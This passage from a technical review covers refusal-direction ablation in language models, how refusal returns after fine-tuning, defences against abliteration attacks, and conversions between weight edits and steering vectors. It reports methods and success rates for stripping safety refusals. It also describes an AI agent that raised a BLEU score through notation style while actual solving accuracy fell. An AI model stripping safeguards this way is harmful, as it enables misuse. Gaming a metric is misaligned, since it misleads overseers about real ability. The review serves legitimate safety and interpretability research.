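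The table gives the share of 100 harmful requests that each model refused.

| Model | Original | After the edit | After SFT | After RLHF | Preservation after SFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.97 | 0.08 | 0.63 | 0.08 | 0.38 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.96 | 0.01 | 0.51 | 0.01 | 0.47 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.98 | 0.04 | 0.45 | 0.03 | 0.56 |
| Qwen3 14B | 0.99 | 0.12 | 0.86 | 0.14 | 0.15 |
| SOLAR 10.7B | 0.60 | 0.04 | 0.62 | 0.10 | −0.04 |
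| Mean | 0.90 | 0.06 | 0.61 | 0.07 | 0.31 |

Preservation measures how much of the edit's effect on behaviour survived the training:

P = (original − after training) / (original − after the edit)

A value of 1 means the whole effect remains, and 0 means the model is back to its original refusal rate. On average, the refusal edit lost 69% of its effect after SFT but only 2% after RLHF.

The brevity edit held up better. It reduced the average answer from 107.8 tokens to 60.7, and the average after SFT was 68.6. Preservation was at least 1 in all three Llama models, but 0.29 in Qwen and −0.03 in SOLAR. The Qwen figure exaggerates the change, because its answers were already short and grew by only about 10 tokens. After RLHF, the average across all five models was 59.4 tokens.

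Qwen and SOLAR also recovered the most refusal. The difference may lie more in the models than in the editing method, because the same two also reverted most after the brevity edit, which was of the same kind in all five models. Their refusal edits removed only part of the direction, with strengths chosen layer by layer, whereas the Llama edits removed it completely. What remained of the direction could also have made recovery easier.

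The figure for SOLAR also overstates how completely the edit failed. The same SFT raised the unedited SOLAR model's refusal rate from 0.60 to 0.79, while the edited model reached only 0.62, so the edit was apparently still preventing some refusals. In the other four models, SFT changed the unedited refusal rate by at most 0.03, so the training had restored refusal in the edited models rather than making every model refuse more.

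Glass and colleagues warn against reading the results as a comparison between SFT and RLHF, because the two used different data and settings. RLHF, for example, used a tenth of SFT's learning rate and fewer than half as many training steps. An edited model that almost never refuses would also give RLHF few refusals to reward, while SFT supplies refusals for the model to copy. The researchers attribute the greater loss of the refusal edit to stronger pressure from the training data, which contained refusals but little that opposed brevity. This is plausible, but they did not test it by varying the number of refusals.

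### The edit stays in the weights

The obvious explanation for the recovery would be that training had put the deleted direction back. Glass and colleagues tested this by measuring the edited matrices. Their first measure, the vector recovery ratio, compares the length of dᵀW, the row that orthogonalisation deletes, before the edit, after the edit and after training:

ρ = (‖dᵀW_trained‖ − ‖dᵀW_edited‖) / (‖dᵀW_original‖ − ‖dᵀW_edited‖)

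The measure is 0 if training has restored none of the length and 1 if it has restored all of it. It averaged 0.004 over 20 runs and never exceeded 0.02. Even for the refusal edit followed by SFT, where much of the behaviour had returned, the average was 0.010. Runs in which more of the behaviour returned did not have reliably higher values (r = 0.23, p = 0.32).

A measure of length alone could miss changes in the row's direction. The researchers therefore also compared the change made by training, U = W_trained − W_edited, with the change made by the edit, E = W_edited − W_original:

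reversal = −⟨U, E⟩ / ‖E‖²

Here ⟨U, E⟩ is the dot product over all entries. If training exactly undid the edit, U would equal −E and the reversal would be 100%. The average reversal was 0.09%. The largest was 0.79%, in the SOLAR model whose refusal rate had returned to its original level.

Training changed what the matrices wrote along d, relative to the original weights, 2.9 times as much as what they wrote along a random direction. But in the six runs where the edit had deleted the direction completely, the change to the row of weights that writes along d had an average cosine similarity of only 0.071 with the deleted row (an angle of about 86 degrees). The matrices had begun to write very slightly along d again, but in response to a different combination of inputs.

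A small experiment described in a forum post is a more extreme example of repair that does not rebuild the original weights. The author set a single weight to zero in an early MLP of OLMo-1B, a model with about a billion parameters. Perplexity, a measure of how badly the model predicts text, rose from 17.4 to 2,884, and the model began to repeat itself. The author then froze the whole network and trained a patch on just the row that had contained the deleted weight. After 400 training steps, perplexity was down to 25.2.

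The patch spread the repair over tens of entries instead of restoring the missing weight. It had nearly three times the norm of the original row and a cosine similarity of only about 0.13 with it. Each row of an MLP's output matrix controls one entry of the residual stream, so the patch wrote to the same entry as the original row but computed the value from different neurons. This is one informal experiment on one deletion, and the repair was tested on only a small sample of text, but it shows that later components can get back a usable signal without the weight that originally wrote it.

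The behaviour removed by the refusal edits probably returned in another way, since so little of the writing along d was restored. Glass and colleagues conclude that the models developed other pathways, but they did not trace any. They also measured only the output matrices of attention and the MLPs, so they would have missed the change if training had made later components more sensitive to a weak signal, as in the earlier example of a reader with a changed threshold.

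### Whether the old direction still matters

Glass and colleagues expect that the old direction no longer controls the refusals that came back, and that steering along it again would not remove them. They did not test this, and no one seems to have published a test yet.

After training, the components of the three Llama models write so little along d that deleting it again would probably change little. But the components that used to respond to d may still do so. If they do, adding d would produce refusals through the old route while the model produces its own through a new one, and an experimenter who saw refusals under steering could not tell which route was responsible.

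One could distinguish these possibilities by adding d to the trained model on harmless requests, which it normally answers. New refusals would suggest that the components that originally read d still work. One could then compute a fresh difference in means between harmful and harmless requests in the same model and delete that direction. If the model then stopped refusing harmful requests, the new route would have its own direction.

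A model may have other routes to refusal before any fine-tuning. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) describes 11 refusal directions in Gemma 2 9B, each computed from a different kind of refusal, such as declining unsafe requests or incomplete ones. The directions were geometrically distinct but shared a large common component, and steering along them had broadly similar effects. After one is deleted, fine-tuning might only need to strengthen what remains of the others, although Glass and colleagues' results do not show whether this happened.

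### Training refusal to survive deletion

Some researchers train models to keep refusing after someone deletes the refusal direction. In *An Embarrassingly Simple Defense Against LLM Abliteration Attacks*, Abu Shairah, Hammoud and colleagues (2025) suspected that refusal was easy to delete because models express it in short, formulaic sentences. They fine-tuned three models on 5,711 ordinary answers and 4,289 longer refusals. Each refusal gave a neutral overview of the topic, then declined and explained why.

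They then computed new refusal directions in each trained model and deleted the one that reduced refusal most while keeping at least 70% of the text coherent. Deletion cut the refusal rate of the ordinary Llama 2 7B model from 100% to 20.7%, but the specially trained version still refused 92.7% of the time. After deletion, the two smaller Qwen models also had refusal rates above 90% with the special training, compared with about 15% without it.

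Deletion did more damage to the specially trained models. In Llama, coherence fell from 100% to 89.1% and accuracy on a general knowledge test from 46.4% to 41.8%. Abu Shairah and colleagues take this as a sign that refusal had become more widely distributed and entangled with other abilities. The scoring of refusals may also explain part of the result, because the judge classified each response as safe or unsafe and might have counted a harmless overview with no refusal after it as a refusal.

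A more direct approach is to delete the direction during training and teach the model to refuse anyway. *Is Abliteration Getting Harder?* (Young, 2026) cites one study in which this kind of adversarial training reduced the success of such attacks on Llama 3 8B from 53% to 10%, and another in which random ablation during training cut attack success by about 95%. These models learn to rebuild refusal without the direction, which may resemble what Glass and colleagues' models did by accident.

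Other defences interfere with the search for the refusal direction. *Decoy Direction Optimization* (2026) alters MLP neurons so that harmful requests produce a large signal at right angles to that direction. The difference in means then points mostly along the decoy, and deleting it leaves refusal in place. A steering vector computed from such a model would probably also point along the decoy, so if it failed to cause refusals, that would be weak evidence that the model's refusal mechanism was broken.

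*Decoy Direction Optimization* acknowledges that attackers who repeatedly recompute the refusal direction remain a challenge for every defence it tested. *INSEP* (2026) argues that earlier defences protect refusal against the removal of one estimated direction but leave harmful and harmless requests easy to tell apart in the activations. Attacks that remove several directions can use this difference between the two kinds of request.

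These models are awkward for testing whether steering restores refusal, because refusal largely remains after the deletion, leaving little to restore.

### Rounding the weights

Quantising a model can be enough to restore unlearned knowledge. Quantisation compresses the model by rounding each weight to one of a limited number of values, so that it needs less memory. *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization* (2024) identified the problem and attributed it to how little unlearning changes the weights.

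*QUAIL* (2026) explains the mechanism. If the weights range from w_min to w_max and each is stored in N bits, the gap between neighbouring stored values is

Δ = (w_max − w_min) / 2^N

If the weights range from −0.8 to 0.8, 4-bit compression rounds them to values 0.1 apart. If unlearning moves a weight from 0.52 to 0.51, both values round to 0.5 and the change disappears. With 8 bits, the rounded values are 0.00625 apart, so 0.52 and 0.51 round to different numbers. When rounding erases most of the changes, the compressed unlearned model becomes nearly the same as the compressed original, and the forgotten knowledge can come back.

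This explanation is incomplete. If weights are spread evenly between the stored values, about one in ten changes of 0.01 will cross a rounding boundary and move the stored weight by a full 0.1. The average change over many weights therefore stays at about 0.01 but becomes much noisier. Whether knowledge returns must depend on how well the useful part of the change survives that noise, as well as on how many weights go back to their old values.

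Glass and colleagues suggest that quantisation could also undo directional edits, but they did not test this. It would probably do so less readily. Rounding an orthogonalised matrix W′ gives W′ + e, where e contains the rounding errors. Since dᵀW′ is zero, the component's output along d depends only on dᵀe, which should mostly add noise and would not normally reproduce the deleted row.

Making larger changes during unlearning offers some protection, but *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization* found that the high learning rate this requires can harm the model's other abilities. *KUDA* (2026) describes an unlearning method whose effects largely survived rounding to 8 and 4 bits, although 4-bit rounding made the models somewhat less useful. Removed behaviour therefore doesn't always return, but an experimenter who edits a model at full precision and steers a compressed copy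 should first check how the copy behaves without the steering vector.

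## Weight edits and activation edits compared

How far a steering vector can undo a weight edit depends on how much of that edit it can reproduce. Directional ablation is exactly equivalent to weight orthogonalisation, but activation edits can only approximate most other weight edits.

### A weight change as a shift in activations

When an editor changes a matrix W by ΔW, its output for an input x shifts by ΔWx. As with pruning and unlearning, a fixed vector v can replace only the average of that shift. If the inputs have mean μ and covariance matrix Σ, the best choice is v = ΔWμ, and the average squared error that remains is

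tr(ΔW Σ ΔWᵀ)

where tr adds up the diagonal entries. This is zero only if ΔWx does not vary between inputs.

The simplest weight change is a rank-one matrix, ΔW = ukᵀ. It produces the shift u(k·x), so it works like a steering vector along u whose strength depends on the input x. Suppose k·x is 4 on harmful prompts and 0 on an equal number of harmless ones. The best constant vector is then 2u, which gives the harmful prompts half the shift they need and also shifts the harmless prompts, which need none.

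These equations are exact for a single matrix whose input stays the same. If an editor changes several layers, the earlier edits also change the input to the later ones by some Δx. The output of a later matrix then changes by

ΔWx + WΔx + ΔWΔx

A first-order approximation drops the last term, which is a product of two changes and is negligible when both are small.

Adila, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Weight Updates as Activation Shifts*, extend this approximation to the gated MLP, the version found in Llama, Gemma and Qwen models. It computes

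MLP(h) = W_d m, where m = φ(W_g h) ⊙ W_u h

Here φ is a nonlinear function, and φ(W_g h) acts as a gate that determines how much of W_u h gets through. If an experimenter shifts the input h by a small δ, the output changes by approximately

W_d[φ′(W_g h) ⊙ W_u h ⊙ W_g δ + φ(W_g h) ⊙ W_u δ]

If an editor changes the three matrices instead, the output changes by approximately

ΔW_d m + W_d[φ′(W_g h) ⊙ W_u h ⊙ ΔW_g h + φ(W_g h) ⊙ ΔW_u h]

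The two brackets have the same form, so shifting the MLP's input by δ can have a similar effect to changing the matrices that multiply it. The correspondence is fairly loose, because one δ can rarely match both ΔW_g h and ΔW_u h, and the best δ is different for each h. The extra term ΔW_d m comes from the change to the output matrix and is easiest to reproduce by adding a vector after the MLP.

Adila and colleagues warn that the approximation may become inaccurate when the changes are large. A first-order argument is therefore weak evidence about very long steering vectors, such as those that repaired the shuffled prompts in the earlier experiment.

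### Converting a weight change into a vector

In October 2026, Kunda, Kurz and colleagues (2026), in *First-Order Steering*, used the same approximation to compute steering vectors from weight changes. They start with a model fine-tuned by low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which leaves the original weights alone and trains a small addition to each matrix, made by multiplying two much thinner matrices. They multiply all these additions by a strength s and consider the activation h(x, s) at some later layer. For small s,

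h(x, s) ≈ h(x, 0) + s · ∂h/∂s

with the derivative taken at s = 0. The derivative is a vector that combines the effects of every changed matrix before that layer, including effects that pass through nonlinear functions. It still depends on the input x, so the researchers average it over a set of prompts. The average is an ordinary steering vector.

This introduces two errors, and the researchers give a bound for each. The first comes from ignoring curvature in the strength s. For a single behaviour, it is at most ½Cs², where C is the sum of the largest second derivatives of the activation's entries, so doubling s can quadruple the bound. The second comes from averaging over inputs, and its mean square is at most L²Q²/2. Here L is the largest distance between two inputs in the sample, and Q is an upper bound on how quickly the derivative changes from one input to another. Both errors are small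 when the weight change acts almost linearly and in much the same way on every prompt.

Kunda and colleagues mainly wanted vectors that still work when added together. Summing weight changes already combines behaviours quite accurately, but steering for several behaviours at once tends to be unreliable. The team reports that its vectors controlled both single and combined behaviours more accurately than existing steering methods. It also developed a way of merging weight changes that reduces the curvature, which made the vectors more accurate.

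The same calculation could provide a vector for reversing a weight edit, using the original weights minus the edited weights as the change and averaging the derivative in the edited model. For a single matrix W orthogonalised against d, the edit removes ddᵀW, so the vector would be d multiplied by the average amount the matrix used to write along d. Unlike a difference in means, this vector includes the amount common to harmful and harmless prompts, but it is still the same for every input.

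### How much a constant vector leaves out

Adila and colleagues also measured how close activation edits can come to fine-tuning. They froze the weights of four models with 1 to 8 billion parameters and trained an edit after every layer:

h → h + W₂W₁h

W₁ reduces the activation to 8 numbers and W₂ expands them back to full size. On six tests, including mathematics, yes-or-no questions and multiple-choice science, average accuracy was within 0.2 to 0.9 percentage points of full fine-tuning, with about 0.04% as many trained parameters. This result does not show that ordinary steering vectors can match fine-tuning, because W₂W₁h varies with the activation, while an ordinary steering vector is fixed.

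Two smaller versions come closer to testing steering vectors. One adds a single trained vector at each layer. The other is a rank-one edit, so it also adds a fixed direction at each layer, but the strength depends on the input. The table shows the average difference in accuracy from full fine-tuning, in percentage points.

| Model | Constant vector | Fixed direction, variable strength |
|---|---|---|
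| Llama 3.2 1B | −2.6 | −2.8 |
| Gemma 3 1B | −4.7 | −1.5 |
| Qwen3 4B | −3.4 | −2.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | −1.7 | −0.9 |

Varying the strength of the edit helped in three of the four models, although the rank-one edit also had twice as many trainable parameters. On some tasks, one direction per layer was not enough. With Qwen3 4B on ListOps, a test of long nested calculations, the constant vectors scored 11.8 points below fine-tuning and the rank-one edits scored 13.5 points below, while the full version with 8 dimensions scored 3.1 points below.

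In theory, weight edits and activation edits can do more together than either can alone. A layer outputs x + F(x), where x is its input and F(x) is what the MLP adds. Changing the MLP's output matrix affects F(x) but not x, while an activation edit after the layer acts on their sum. Using both lets a designer adjust x and F(x) independently. When Adila and colleagues trained both kinds of edit at once, the two edits ended up making largely the same changes, so they constrained the edits to write in orthogonal directions.

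The measured gains were modest. Across nine combinations of model and task, the constrained version beat full fine-tuning and each method used alone in three, by at most 0.6 points, tied in two and did worse in four. The researchers advertise a gain of up to 3.8 points, which matches the difference from a rank-8 LoRA on yes-or-no questions in the smallest Llama model. A rank-16 LoRA came within 0.1 points of the combined method on the same test.

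### Output columns as conditional steering

Neuron i in an MLP adds aᵢ(x)dᵢ to the residual stream, where aᵢ(x) is its activation and dᵢ is its column of the output matrix. Adding a vector u to that column is a rank-one edit that makes the neuron also add aᵢ(x)u. This extra term is a steering vector along u that appears only when the neuron is active.

In *Scalpel and Brush*, Koltcov, Ignatenko and colleagues (2026) describe an AI agent that found edits of this kind. They gave it the weights of Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B-Instruct and asked it to improve the model's answers to differential equations, as scored by BLEU, which here measured how closely an answer's notation matched that of a reference solution.

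In one of three runs, the agent changed 85 output columns in the last layer. It first trained a linear detector on the activations of those 85 neurons, to recognise when the model was about to choose whether to write a brace. It then added a multiple cⱼ of one direction u to each column j, so that the MLP's output gained

u(c₁a₁ + c₂a₂ + … + c₈₅a₈₅)

The sum in brackets is the detector's output, which determines when u appears and how strongly. The detector wrongly responded to only 0.3% of other positions. BLEU on equations with polynomial right-hand sides rose from 0.363 to 0.884.

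In another run, the agent edited 64 columns in two earlier layers, and BLEU on the same equations rose to 0.589. A random direction in the same columns scored 0.359, slightly below the unedited model, so the improvement depended on the direction and not just on changing the columns.

However, the edited models were no better at solving equations. They solved 80 to 84% of second-order equations correctly, compared with 88% before the edits. The agent had mostly made the model write its answers in the style of the references. As with steered outputs, a higher score here would be misleading evidence of improved ability.

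A constant vector makes an orthogonalised model refuse some harmless requests, and conditional edits could reduce these refusals. An editor could add the deleted direction d to the output columns of neurons that respond to harmful requests, which would restore part of the row that orthogonalisation deleted. Restoring the whole row would recover the original matrix. Edits can therefore range from a constant vector, which restores none of the input-dependence, to a full reversal, which restores all of it.

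### Using a steering vector to choose the edits

An editor need not search for suitable neurons by hand. Sun, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Steer2Edit*, use steering vectors to decide which attention heads and neurons to edit, and by how much. They first compute a difference in means for the output of every attention block and every MLP, comparing responses that show a behaviour with responses that do not. If v is the resulting vector, scaled to length 1, a component with output matrix W receives the change

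ΔW = λvkᵀ, where k = Wᵀv / ‖Wᵀv‖

The change writes only along v, and k makes it strongest on inputs for which the component already writes most along v. To set λ, the researchers calculate the component's importance score g, the cosine similarity between v and the component's average output. They then use

λ = sign(g) · max(|g| − ρα, 0) / (ρ(1 − α))

where ρ and α control the total size of the edit and how many components it leaves alone. If ρ = 0.5 and α = 0.2, components with scores of 0.3, 0.05 and −0.2 receive values of 0.5, 0 and −0.25. The method therefore strengthens heads that support the behaviour, weakens heads that oppose it, and ignores those with little influence.

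Substituting k into the first formula gives ΔW = avvᵀW with a = λ/‖Wᵀv‖, the amplification formula from the discussion of deleted directions. Like any amplification, *Steer2Edit* could therefore help after a partial deletion but not after full orthogonalisation against v.

The researchers compared their edits with three steering methods by plotting how strongly each controlled a behaviour against average accuracy on unrelated tasks. At equal accuracy, their method beat the best steering method by 17.2% in refusing harmful requests disguised by attackers, 9.8% in preferring truthful answers and 12.2% in shortening chains of thought. One steering method, contrastive activation addition, did about as well on refusal in Mistral 7B but much worse on the other two behaviours.

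This is good evidence that selective edits can have fewer side effects than a uniform push, but weaker evidence that weights are a better place to intervene. *Steer2Edit* changed chosen components throughout the network, while two of the three steering methods acted at a single layer. Sun, Yan and colleagues also searched over three settings for their own method. The edits for refusal and truthfulness were concentrated in a few attention heads, while those for shorter reasoning covered MLP neurons across many layers. The refusal result agrees with the earlier finding that refusal vectors work mainly through what heads copy, and the spread of the reasoning edits may explain why steering at one layer hardly shortened the reasoning.

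### Storing input-dependent steering in the weights

The weights can also hold steering whose direction changes with the input. Zhu and Khalili (2026), in *WAQS*, begin with a probe, a function trained to tell from an activation x whether a concept is present. Theirs is quadratic:

f(x) = xᵀAx + w·x + b

where A is a symmetric matrix. To strengthen the concept, they move x in the direction that raises f fastest, which is the gradient 2Ax + w. The steered activation is

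x′ = x + α(2Ax + w) = (I + 2αA)x + αw

If x comes from a linear layer with weights W and bias c, so that x = Wh + c, then

x′ = (I + 2αA)Wh + (I + 2αA)c + αw

An editor can therefore replace W with (I + 2αA)W and the bias with the last two terms. The edited model gives exactly the same output as run-time steering, with no extra computation. Zhu and Khalili prove that steering with a smooth probe f can be written into the weights in this way only if f is at most quadratic, because the gradient step must be a linear map plus a constant, which requires f to have constant second derivatives.

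The exact result does not extend to steering the whole residual stream, because part of the stream bypasses each layer unchanged and no weight matrix on that path can absorb the factor I + 2αA. This steering generally has to be done at run time. Adding a constant vector is an exception, because an output bias can do it.

Zhu and Khalili also tested whether it matters that the steering direction varies between inputs. They steered Llama 2 7B towards truthful answers through one attention head, using either the direction 2Ax + w, which depends on the input x, or its average over the training data. Both versions used the same trained probe. The main score in the table multiplies the share of true answers by the share of informative ones, so a model cannot score well by avoiding questions.

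| Steering direction | True × informative (%) | True (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Quadratic probe, varies with input | 20.43 | 41.62 |
| Same probe, averaged | 13.47 | 38.63 |
| Difference in means | 18.82 | 39.53 |

Averaging the direction removed most of the advantage, and the averaged direction scored below an ordinary difference in means. This comparison is unusually clean because the two versions have the same average direction and differ only in whether the direction varies. But it covers only one model and one task, and the benefit was less clear elsewhere. Three kinds of attack on refusal succeeded at rates of 9, 4.0 and 1.0% with quadratic steering, compared with 10, 7.8 and 1.0% with a difference in means. The researchers say their method had the lowest rate for all three, but another steering method had a rate of 0% for the first.

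### Adding weight differences

*Steer2Edit* converts activation vectors into weight edits. A different approach is to find the direction in the weights from the start. *Steering Language Models with Weight Arithmetic*, a post on research from the MATS training programme, describes how to do this by fine-tuning two copies of a model. One copy trains on responses that show a trait and the other on responses that show its opposite. If their weights are θ₊ and θ₋, the direction is

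w = θ₊ − θ₋

Much of what both copies learned, such as the format of the training examples, should cancel. The experimenter then adds a multiple of w to the weights of the original model or a related one.

The paper compares this with steering by persona vectors, which are differences in mean activations for character traits. The training data was deliberately narrow, and the test questions were quite different from it. Activation steering was surprisingly weak at reducing sycophancy. Adding the weight direction w worked better and could change an answer's content as well as its tone. It also generalised further in tests of ethical choices. When the model reasoned before answering, activation steering more often made the final answer inconsistent with the reasoning.

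One of their experiments resembles restoring a removed behaviour. They trained a model never to refuse problems from GSM8K, a collection of school arithmetic questions, and then tried to make it refuse harmful requests written in the style of those problems. They had only a narrow set of extremely harmful questions to build the correction from. Adding the weight direction worked, but adding an activation vector built from the same refusal data did not. Mixing refusals into the original training also worked surprisingly well.

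This comparison is more informative than many because both methods used the same refusal data. However, one method fine-tuned the model on the data while the other only averaged activations, so the difference may partly reflect how much each method could learn. Persona vectors were also the only kind of activation steering tested. *First-Order Steering* suggests a useful follow-up, which is to convert w into a steering vector and test it on the same requests. If that vector worked, the weakness would lie in averaging the activations, and if it failed, the task would probably need a shift that varies with the input.

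A commenter on the post tried a rough replication. The weight method changed moral judgements in the intended direction and scored 19.0 on the commenter's measure of selective control, compared with 17.4 for a carefully written prompt. Eight activation methods scored higher, with directional ablation reaching 52.9. But the commenter took the activation results from an earlier set of runs and calibrated the two kinds of steering differently, so the scores are not a reliable way to rank weight steering against activation steering. They suggest that the choice of activation method can matter a great deal.

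Weight edits can also have broad side effects. *C-ΔΘ* (2026) compared weight arithmetic with an edit restricted to the circuit (connected components) responsible for refusing a particular kind of harm. When both methods were set to produce the same refusal rate on harmful requests, weight arithmetic almost always led to more refusals of harmless ones. The weight arithmetic direction covered all the linear layers, so it probably changed many components that had little to do with the target behaviour, a weakness that uniform steering largely shares.

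### Separating the source of a signal from its carriers

Changing a behaviour by editing a component does not establish that the behaviour originates there. If activation patching on a component restores a behaviour, the component carries a signal that matters, but it may only pass on what an earlier component produced.

Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026) deal with this in *Weight Patching* by copying weights. They give the same prompt to a base model and a version trained to follow instructions, then replace the weights of only one attention head or neuron in the base model with those from the trained version.

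The toy network from earlier shows why the two methods can disagree. Suppose training made the writer add 5d but did not change the reader, which already responded to d. In the base model, the writer adds nothing and the reader outputs 0. Copying the writer's trained weights into the base model makes the writer add 5d, and the reader then outputs 3. Copying the reader's weights has no effect because they are the same in both models. Copying either component's activation, the writer's 5d or the reader's 3, produces the output of 3. Activation patching therefore identifies both components, while weight patching identifies only the writer.

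To measure success, the researchers use a steering vector as a reference. They compute the average difference between the trained model's activations with and without an instruction, at a layer where adding this vector to the base model makes it follow the instruction. If F is the similarity between an activation and this vector, the effect of copying one component's weights is

(F_patched − F_base) / (F_trained − F_base)

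averaged over prompts. A value of 1 means that the copied weights fully restore the internal signal. For comparison, the researchers calculate the same fraction after copying the component's activation from the trained model, still with the same prompt in both runs. This form of activation patching avoids the altered prompts that experimenters normally need, so the two methods differ only in what they copy.

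The experiments covered six instructions that a program can check, with writing entirely in capital letters as the main example. In Llama 3.2 3B, activation patching mostly identified attention heads in the middle layers, while weight patching identified neurons in the early layers. Disabling a few of those heads sharply reduced the model's ability to follow the instruction, but restoring them in the base model recovered little of that ability. Disabling the early neurons did more damage, and restoring them recovered much more. This is what we would expect if the neurons produce the signal and the heads collect it and pass it on.

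The researchers also traced which neurons feed into the heads. In the 3B model, these neurons overlapped with those found by weight patching by 35% on average for the 20 highest-ranked heads, and by 54% for the best-matching head. The overlap supports a connection between the two groups, but other sources may also contribute.

The weights that determine when the neurons fire mattered more than their output columns. A constant steering vector cannot reproduce the effect of changing those weights.

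Sun, Zhang and colleagues also compared a first-order estimate of each component's effect with the effect measured by copying its weights. The estimate took seconds and the exact method took days, so the estimate is a practical way to make a shortlist, but it agreed less well with the exact method in the larger models. The 1,000 neurons that each method ranked highest overlapped by 80% in the 3B model, 53% in an 8B model and 49% in a 13B model.

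These findings come from a small set of instructions, which the researchers chose because a steering vector worked for them. The method would still suit edited models well. An experimenter could copy weights from the original model into an unlearned one, where training has changed nearly every weight, to find which changes suppress an answer. Copying weights between an edited model and its later fine-tuned version could also locate the new routes to refusal that Glass and colleagues inferred but did not trace.

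Each kind of intervention supports a different causal claim. Steering tests only the later components that respond to the vector. If deleting weights stops a behaviour, the behaviour depended on those weights, but they may only have passed the signal along. If copying in trained weights produces the behaviour with no added activation, that is stronger evidence that those weights are a source of it, at least relative to the model that lacked them.

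### What the comparisons hold equal

Some activation edits can be written exactly as weight edits, so whether an edit is applied to weights or activations cannot by itself explain a difference in behaviour. The comparisons above also differ in what the edits can do and how researchers found them. The table shows what the most relevant experiments held constant.

| Aspect | Comparison | Held equal | Still different |
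|---|---|---|---|
| Generalisation | Weight arithmetic and persona vectors, for refusal | Refusal data | Fine-tuning against averaging |
| Dependence on input | Zhu and Khalili's varying and averaged directions | Model, probe, head and training data | Only the variation between inputs |
| Side effects | Sun, Yan and colleagues' edits and three steering methods | Accuracy on unrelated tasks | Which components change, and how many settings the researchers searched |
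| Source of a behaviour | Sun, Zhang and colleagues' weight and activation patching | Models, prompts and score | Whether they copied weights or activations |

The clearest evidence on input dependence comes from comparing two versions of one activation edit, rather than comparing weight edits with activation edits. The evidence that weight edits generalise better is weaker, because fine-tuning can learn much more from the same examples than averaging activations can.

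The table omits persistence because none of these studies compared it directly. Weight edits and vectors stored as biases both remain in the model file, but further training may still undo their effect on behaviour.

In a matched test, researchers would orthogonalise one copy of a model, apply directional ablation to another, and fine-tune both on the same data, keeping the ablation on in the second copy. Both copies would give identical outputs at the start, but only the orthogonalised one could learn to write along the deleted direction again. Glass and colleagues found that writing along this direction barely returned even when refusal did, so refusal would probably return in both copies.
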